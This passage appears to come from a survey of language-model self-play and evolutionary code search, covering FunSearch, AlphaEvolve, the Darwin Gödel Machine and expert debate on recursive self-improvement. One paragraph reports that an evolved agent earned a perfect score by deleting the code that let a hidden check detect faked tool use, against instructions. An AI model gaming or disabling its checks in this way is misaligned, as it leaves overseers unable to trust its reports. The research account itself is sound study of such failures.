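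The best reason to think the limits are temporary is that researchers have removed or delayed several of them with fairly simple changes. Comparing questions with earlier ones stopped R-Zero's decline over five rounds, filtering out ambiguous programs prevented collapse in Python, and a suitable learning rule kept the theorem prover improving for 200 rounds. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In board games, more computing power kept improving play until it was close to perfect, and there is far more to discover in mathematics than in a game on a small board. With an exact verifier, a solver can keep finding proofs that it couldn't produce with its original weights.

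The opposing case is that the repairs used help from outside the loop. Bailey and colleagues used human-derived theorems and adjusted the guide after reading its problems, Pu and colleagues used a Python interpreter, and R-Diverse used a second model trained on code. Computation can reveal consequences of what a model already knows, but it can't establish whether a new drug works or what a customer wants. A model also can't confirm its answers by checking that they agree, because they may all share the same mistake.

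For tasks without an exact check, a model acting as judge offers only limited protection against reward hacking, because it makes many errors that a solver can exploit. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead the judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a written list of criteria and from 64% to 84% with one.

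The limits in mathematics and programming therefore look mostly practical so far, but a closed loop faces a more basic limit when the answer depends on facts about the world that the model doesn't have. The main reason for doubt even in mathematics is that progress may depend on human targets. When Bailey and colleagues removed these targets, the proposer produced many difficult theorems, but a solver that practised on them did no better on the original targets than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. That version used a single fixed prompt and no guide, and they didn't test whether its solver had improved at other kinds of mathematics.

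## Breeding programs and agents with language models

Self-play training changes a model's weights, but selection can also be used to improve a program while the weights stay fixed. A language model reads existing programs and writes altered versions, an automatic test scores them, and the better ones become parents of the next versions. Since the model doesn't learn from its successes, an improvement lasts only if the system stores the program that contains it. Progress therefore depends more on selection here than in Go or in population-based training, where gradient descent also improves the networks.

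The same fixed test scores every competing program and serves as the verifier, so the programs don't need to compete head-to-head. Ranking them by a single score also rules out rock-paper-scissors cycles.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system of this kind. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three points on a line (lines can wrap around the edges), and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has 4 of the grid's 9 points, but nobody knows how large it is in eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points.

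The researchers wrote a skeleton program that adds points one at a time, always choosing the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that sets the priorities, starting from one that treats all points alike. A program's score is the size of the set it builds. Each step goes as follows:

1. Choose at random one of several separate populations of programs, called islands.
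2. Pick two programs from that island, favouring high scores and short code.
3. Show them to the language model, the weaker one first, followed by the heading of an unwritten third function, which the model completes.
4. Run the new program. Discard it if it fails or produces an invalid set, and otherwise store it on the same island.

Every four hours, the system ranks the islands by their best program and deletes all the programs on the worse half. It restarts each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Between resets, a weaker island can develop its own approach without competing against the leaders.

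FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. The search also improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions. The first program it found raised this bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the code, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound was still much higher, at 2.756.

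FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one by one. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. If an item of size 7 arrives when one bin has 10 units free and another has 25, best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 3 units that may never be filled. The evolved rules typically choose the emptier bin unless the fit is very tight. On one set of tests with 100,000 items, best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and the evolved rule exceeded it by 0.03%.

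These results are superhuman on the stated tasks, and FunSearch reached them without using opponents or training its model on the problems. It generated about a million samples with a fast, fairly ordinary model, so much of its success came from trying many ideas and checking them reliably.

### AlphaEvolve and simpler rivals

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can evolve code in any programming language and isn't limited to one function in a skeleton. *MadEvolve* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and how much their code differs from that of other programs. Each cell keeps its best program and discards the rest, so programs compete only with similar ones, and a long program can't displace a short one that works differently.

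The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's engineering uses as data-centre scheduling, faster matrix multiplication, circuit design and improving code produced by compilers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, alongside other tools, to 67 mathematical problems. Later researchers built on the method. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), for example, uses OpenEvolve, an open-source program inspired by AlphaEvolve, to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern.

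A short program can check most of the mathematical constructions, so their validity isn't in much doubt. It is less clear that AlphaEvolve's elaborate search was necessary. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, reports matching or beating its published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems:

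- Independent sampling asks the model for many programs and keeps the best one at the end.
- Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. The programs' scores don't affect which ones it shows.

With a budget of $20 per problem, sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four problems. It did much worse on the 11-dimensional kissing-number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. It found an arrangement of 438 spheres, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the search method.

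A fairer comparison is with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that uses islands and rejects near-duplicates. With the same budget, prompts and model family, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling matched or beat it on four. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, but one of its developers helped with the runs. Both simple methods also beat it on eight of ten programming problems when each method could generate 50 programs.

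For many of these problems, generating varied programs and picking the best one at the end was enough. Selection among parents may therefore contribute less than the design of these systems suggests.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this kind of search to coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run software. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

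1. Choose a parent from the archive of all working agents so far.
2. Have a language model study the parent's failures on a coding benchmark and propose one improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

If α is an agent's benchmark score and n is the number of its working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

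1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. The formula gives more weight to strong agents, but also to agents with few children.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The table gives the score of the best agent from each version of the method.

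| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always choose the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row shows that the search made almost no progress without an archive. But that version keeps the newest agent whatever its score, so a harmful change affects every later agent. The third row is a better test of strict selection because only the current best agent reproduces. That version improved substantially but finished about 10 points behind the full method on SWE-bench and 8 behind on Polyglot. One reason may be that the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A search that built only on the current best agent would have discarded them.

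The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks, so a gap of 8 points is four tasks. Choosing the best of many agents also favours lucky ones, and the winner scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, compared with 38.0% on the 50 tasks. Repeating the full method three times gave an average of 40.7% on the 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the method's lead.

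A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the versions in the last two rows. The evolved agents also tended to cost more to run. Some of their improvements were better tools, such as one that replaces a specific piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. Others were procedures, such as attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best answer, which improves results partly by using more computation.

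The improvements transferred unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, but the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. An agent evolved mainly on Python tasks also did well in other programming languages. When the researchers replaced the underlying Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one point after the model was changed. All of these tests involve programming, so they don't show transfer to other kinds of work.

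Zhang and colleagues also found a clear case of reward hacking in a separate experiment, where they tried to evolve agents that would stop the language model from pretending to have used a tool. The system inserted special markers whenever the model really used a tool, and a hidden check treated any markers in the model's own text as signs of a fake. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still fake tool use, but the check could no longer detect it. Such hacking was more common when the agents could see the checking code.

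Later systems change how the search chooses parents or what it can rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable.

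### Programs that fight earlier winners

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) brings opponents back into this kind of search. It uses Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Warriors can overwrite any part of the memory, including their own code and their opponents'. The researchers, from MIT and the AI company Sakana AI, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write and alter the warriors.

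At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors split a fixed amount of credit equally. In a battle between two warriors, the credit totals 2 points. If one crashes a quarter of the way through, it earns 0.25 points and the survivor earns 1.75. A warrior therefore gains both by surviving and by eliminating its opponent early.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one of these specialists won or tied. But the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors, so most had learned to handle a narrow range of opponents.

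The search then ran in rounds. Each round evolved a new warrior in battles that included the winners of earlier rounds, which stayed unchanged. Over 96 runs with different starting warriors, the average share of human-written warriors that the new winner beat or tied rose from round to round. Because none of these human-written warriors took part in training, the rise is evidence of real improvement, though only within Core War.

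Winners from separate runs also became more alike in how well they did against each human opponent, though their code remained about as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The effect was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs. Behaviour also changed less from round to round as a run went on, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of a growing group. Core War can in principle run any computation, but the results look more like slow convergence on one good general style than an endless supply of new strategies.

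When each round used up to ten earlier winners instead of just the latest one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among trios of warriors fell by 77%. Within each round, the search used a MAP-Elites grid that sorted warriors by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used. Replacing the grid with a single cell, so that only the best warrior survived, produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

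### Archives against strict culling

Keeping a varied archive worked better than keeping only the top performer in both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Digital Red Queen. The two experiments had different tasks and different kinds of archive, which makes the result more convincing. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) adds evidence from programs for optimisation problems. Choosing more varied parents helped every method it tested, most of all ReEvo, which tended to keep elaborating on a few successful ideas.

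The success of sequential sampling is consistent with this, because the method lets any program that runs become a parent, however low its score, which is almost the opposite of strict culling. Its success also suggests that an archive doesn't need complicated rules, since choosing at random among working programs was often enough, at least with budgets of about $20.

Strict culling is also risky when scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to evolve procedures for answering competition math questions with a small language model. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on new questions, compared with about 5 points for asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had partly selected procedures that got lucky, much as Pollack and Blair's backgammon champions lost their places to lucky challengers. Retesting the most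 promising candidates on more questions produced a better winner.

An archive doesn't guarantee that a search keeps finding new ideas. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs, each of 100 search steps, from four systems. About 30% of the lines of code added during a run were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier. In mathematics, the best program was typically only six generations from the starting one, and most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the best program. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

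Some of this waste may be unavoidable, since nobody can know in advance which weak program will lead to a strong one. The comparisons so far support moderate pruning, which means discarding programs that don't work, comparing similar ones with each other, and keeping some weaker but different ones as possible parents. They don't show how large an archive should be, or whether its advantage would last in much longer searches.

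### Limits set by the scorer and the model

Each search needs a scorer written for its task. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when programs can be tested quickly and the score measures how much better one is than another. They considered theorem proving unsuitable because it was unclear how to score partial progress on a proof. Even for suitable problems, setup can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their goals and scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

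A scorer can also reward the wrong thing without any obvious hacking. Pelleriti and colleagues retested four systems' programs for competitive programming problems on private tests that the search hadn't used. Two of the systems had overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

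How people formulate a problem can limit progress more than the search method does. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482 with the same budget. The reformulation, which people had to supply, improved the bound about 20 times as much as the original search had.

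The language model usually stays fixed too, so what the search finds on one problem doesn't make the model better at the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly avoids this because it produces an agent that can work on many programming tasks. But its agents could change only the tools and procedures around the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future versions rewrite the model's training code, which they did not attempt because of the computing it would require.

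## What researchers expect and what AI companies do

Few experiments in language-model self-play have used close to the resources a leading AI company spends on its main model, so expectations about self-play at that scale still rest partly on judgement. The people who built the game-playing systems disagree about what to expect, and one of the earliest enthusiasts has since narrowed his claims.

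### The case for growth without bound

In an early OpenAI email made public through the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, co-founder Ilya Sutskever called self-play a key path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He argued that agents of similar ability always give one another the right level of challenge, whether they are children or superintelligences. Because an agent can meet that challenge only by outsmarting the others, he reasoned, agents must become more intelligent "without bound". He also thought self-play could get "something out of nothing", because a contest with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

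The claim about matched opponents has held up well since Pollack and Blair's experiments with backgammon. The claim about outsmarting them is weaker, because an agent can beat an equal opponent or a stronger one without becoming more intelligent in any general sense. For example, the program that beats KataGo with the ring attack loses to amateurs. Sutskever's conclusion follows only if better general reasoning remains the easiest way to win at every level of the contest, and none of the games studied so far clearly meets that condition.

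David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In an interview reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an incredible shortcut. He compared systems that learn for themselves to a renewable energy source because they could go on learning forever.

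Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, developed this argument in a 2025 paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". Their agents would keep adapting for months or years instead of being trained once, and use a learned model of the world to predict the consequences of their actions. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, the paper predicts that experience will become the main source of improvement and eventually far outgrow the supply of human data.

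Experience in this sense includes much more than self-play. An agent that ran chemistry experiments would learn from experience without competing against a copy of itself. Failures of self-play therefore don't refute Silver's argument. AlphaZero's success is also weaker evidence for it than it might seem, because AlphaZero could easily generate experience in an exact simulator.

Among the projects Silver contributed to, AlphaGo Zero became stronger without human games, but AlphaStar and AlphaProof relied heavily on human material. A system may therefore need human data to get started, though that data could still limit it later, as Silver claims. Outside games, nobody has shown a system getting past that limit by experience alone.

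### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach. Its stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April 2026, it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest seed round ever, at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) puts the valuation at $5.1 billion and notes that the company had no established commercial product. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

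By September Ineffable had hired six people as cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, and three of them (Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh) had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Oh will run reinforcement learning. Czarnecki also led the study that compared games to spinning tops, so the company has people who know what a league can do and how cycles can stall it. The fourth DeepMind hire, Lasse Espeholt, helped build Google's weather-prediction models. The other two are Alexandre Laterre, formerly head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham, from one of Ineffable's first investors.

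Press coverage of Silver's company up to September 2026 describes funding, hiring and hardware, but reports no trained system or experimental result. Exame presents AlphaZero's self-play as the main reference for the project, and Folha de Pernambuco mentions robotics and power grids as possible applications. Neither explains how the company would score an agent's performance in tasks without rules that determine a winner. The funding shows that investors trust Silver's record, but it is not evidence that the method works.

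### Why Go may be the wrong model

Noam Brown, who helped create the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus and now works at OpenAI, discussed self-play in June 2025 on the Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said many people see it as the next and perhaps last step to superintelligence, because language models seem to be following AlphaGo's path. AlphaGo first learned from human games, as language models learn from internet text. It then used search to choose better moves, much as newer models reason at length before answering. Self-play made Go programs far better than people, and language models had not yet had an equivalent.

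Brown thinks the comparison fails at that last step. He says self-play in a two-player zero-sum game is guaranteed to lead to the minimax strategy, which is usually what the designers want, though this holds only for suitable training methods. Outside such games, he said, "that's actually not a useful policy anymore". In mathematics, one model could set hard questions for another to answer, but the first might just set 30-digit multiplications, which are very difficult for a language model and teach it little of interest.

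Many later methods reward questions of intermediate difficulty, which rules out impossible problems but still allows pointless ones. If a solver gets half of all eight-digit multiplications right, a proposer rewarded most for a 50% success rate could get the maximum reward by setting only those. Bailey and colleagues used a guide to give such problems lower scores, but people had specified what it should look for. When the interviewer asked Brown what objective should replace winning, he said only that many people were thinking about it.

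Brown's doubts come partly from Diplomacy. He first treated the game like poker and looked for an equilibrium strategy, but found that this didn't work in a game that requires cooperation. He compared playing that way to speaking English at a table where everyone else speaks French. Even in poker, the equilibrium strategy wins less from weak players than a strategy adapted to their mistakes. In the mid-2010s, programs needed about 10,000 hands to learn an opponent's habits, while good human players needed about a dozen.

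Brown still expects a lot from competition, but in a different form. He called today's systems "the cavemen of AI". Modern people aren't biologically smarter than cavemen, he argued, but they have inherited what billions of others discovered while cooperating and competing over thousands of years. Billions of AI systems might build up something similar. His idea resembles Leibo and colleagues' guess that people escape strategic cycles through cultural memory. It also emphasizes passing on knowledge, which removing the losers could undermine if their useful discoveries are lost. Brown described no experiment that tests the idea and declined to explain how OpenAI was approaching it.

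Sutskever has also moved away from his early position. In 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that self-play had interested him because it could create models with computing power but no data. But he called the traditional approach, in which agents compete, "too narrow". He thinks agents learn little from such contests beyond negotiation, conflict, some social skills and strategy.

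The evidence partly supports Sutskever. Agents trained on hide-and-seek had little advantage on new tasks, but Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training a language model on a three-card poker game improved its mathematics, which one would not expect from his list.

Sutskever added that self-play "did find a home" in related methods. In debate, models argue for opposing answers. In prover-verifier training, one model writes a solution and another looks for mistakes in it. The opponent in these methods critiques useful work, so winning is more closely tied to the quality of the answer. A critic can still miss an error or reward an answer that only looks convincing.

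Sutskever also believes that language models from different companies resemble one another because they learned from much the same text. A population of copies of one such model would start with even less variety, and copying the winners would reduce it further. He suggested that competition could help if each agent saw what the others were trying and had a reason to try something else. This would reward agents directly for being different, as Zahavy and colleagues did with their team of chess players.

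### An older doubt about games

Soon after AlphaZero appeared, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine, "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily" (*Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World*, 2018). Games come with a clear objective, while a self-driving car has to balance speed, law and safety. He gave the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Tay's goal was to engage people, and in an early case of reward hacking, it learned that racist insults did this best.

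Other researchers in the same article emphasised the importance of the simulator. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out that the successes had all come in worlds a computer can simulate perfectly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that a learned model of a complex reality is very different from a true model.

Later work weakened the objection about simulators but did not remove it. MuZero planned with a learned model, and the driving policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues handled roads recorded from real traffic, but both still trained in simulators. By 2019, a program had reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, which the article had described as beyond AI's reach.

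Domingos's point about objectives has held up better. Pu and colleagues' training loop collapsed without a step to remove ambiguous problems, and the evolved agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment got a perfect score by disabling the check. Both failures came from how the systems set or scored tasks, and stronger competition would not have fixed either.

### What AlphaGo Zero seemed to show in 2017

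AlphaGo Zero also revived an argument about whether general capability could arrive suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated this since 2008. Hanson expected general AI to require a great many tools and a lot of accumulated knowledge, supplied gradually by many organisations. Yudkowsky thought a few design insights might be enough, and that one project could then quickly get far ahead of the rest.

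In October 2017, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. A fairly simple program from a single laboratory had become stronger than its predecessors without using centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He argued that one more such tool tells us little about how many tools a general intelligence would need.

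Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was interested in AlphaGo Zero's training loop, in which the network learns to imitate its own search. He proposed using a similar loop to train AI systems to act on human judgement, with many calls to a weak model replacing the search. In 2018 he argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it, so he expected progress to be fast but to build up visibly.

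Yudkowsky's claim about human knowledge has since held for chess and shogi, but not for StarCraft II or for Diplomacy among human-like players. Language-model self-play also needs human text to begin. His claim about simple designs has held up better, since one general kind of network now writes software, proves theorems and holds conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a need for many separately built tools. But the network gets its breadth from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

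Hanson also expected no single project to get far ahead. In autumn 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and was three points behind on another. This fits Hanson's expectation, though a later jump is still possible. Christiano's loop has spread beyond board games, most clearly to AlphaProof. Self-play with language models has usually added a few percentage points at a time, which looks gradual. But these experiments haven't tested the case Yudkowsky had in mind, because none of them produced a system that was good at improving itself in general.

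### Self-play among DeepMind's routes

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, ask how AI might develop after it reaches the human level. They describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and discuss four routes to it:

- scaling up the methods that produced AGI
- shifting to a new paradigm
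- combining many agents into large collectives
- recursive improvement, in which AI helps to produce better AI

These routes can operate at the same time. Self-play fits best under recursive improvement, which includes AI systems creating better training data for their successors, though it isn't one of the four routes itself. Genewein and colleagues suggest that data from agents' own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may relieve a shortage of human data. A league of competing agents would also be a collective, though AlphaStar's league existed to train its members rather than to solve problems as a group.

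They estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, spending 2.5 and algorithms 3, for a product of 11.25, which they round down. How fast capability would then grow is uncertain. In board games, each tenfold increase in training compute added a fixed number of Elo points, so a program whose compute grew tenfold a year would gain that number every year until it played perfectly. Steady growth like this is at the slow end of the range they consider.

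Much faster growth would need feedback, with each improvement speeding up the next. Suppose a system's capability doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three, with the time halving at every step. The total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches two years, so capability would become infinite by then. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, because finite systems normally run into limits first. AlphaZero had only weak feedback, because a better network produced better games but didn't design faster chips or better learning algorithms.

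Much current investment targets this stronger feedback. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the startup Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Another startup, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. OpenAI has hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead work on recursive self-improvement. These plans have more in common with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents rewrite code and test results determine what to keep, than with two copies of a program playing a game against each other.

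### What frontier companies disclose

The most capable models of 2026 have far broader abilities than any agent trained mainly by self-play. Genewein and colleagues list work that companies and researchers have attributed to these models, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. One model also translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks.

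Software can check much of this work by running a proof through Lean, testing the translated program or trying to exploit the vulnerability. An even larger claim came in November 2026, when the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Zvi's account is second-hand and doesn't describe how the model was trained.

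What companies have disclosed about training starts with human text. Brown told Latent Space that OpenAI's released models go through pretraining followed by two later stages, and he described pretraining as learning from huge amounts of internet data. In November 2026, Zvi reported that OpenAI had published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. If p is the probability that a model gives to each actual next word or piece of a word, then

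perplexity = e^(−average of log p)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's proposal suggests that predicting text is still central to its training, though models may now write some of that text.

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, reinforcement learning after pretraining has substantially improved reasoning in mathematics and code, where programs can check the results. Extending it to open-ended tasks is harder because reliable rewards are scarce. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has teams producing new training environments, sometimes inspired by the benchmarks they want to score well on. He thinks this could help explain why models do better on tests than in practical use.

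Brown disputes that this training works only where answers are easy to check. He cites OpenAI's Deep Research, a popular product that writes reports on questions that often have no single right answer. The example shows that a model can become useful at such work, but he didn't explain what rewards produced the improvement.

| Part of a frontier model's training | What is public |
|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Disclosed, though often without the exact data |
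| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Disclosed in outline; the full mix of tasks is unknown |
| Debate or prover-verifier training | Sutskever believes companies use such methods; extent unknown |
| Self-play between copies of a flagship model | Unknown |
| A league or population that removes weaker models | Unknown |

Companies publish research on self-play. Google DeepMind described AlphaProof in detail, and Wei and colleagues used a Meta model for their experiments in breaking and repairing software. Neither publication shows that the method went into a company's main product. Brown confirmed in 2025 that OpenAI's multi-agent team was interested in both cooperation and competition, but he had no results to announce. Companies have commercial reasons to keep a successful method secret, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

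Language models could already write software, solve difficult mathematics problems and produce research reports when Brown described self-play as the step they had not yet taken. They gained these abilities from human text and from later training that, by his account, did not include an equivalent of AlphaZero's self-play. It is unknown whether self-play has contributed to the models released since.
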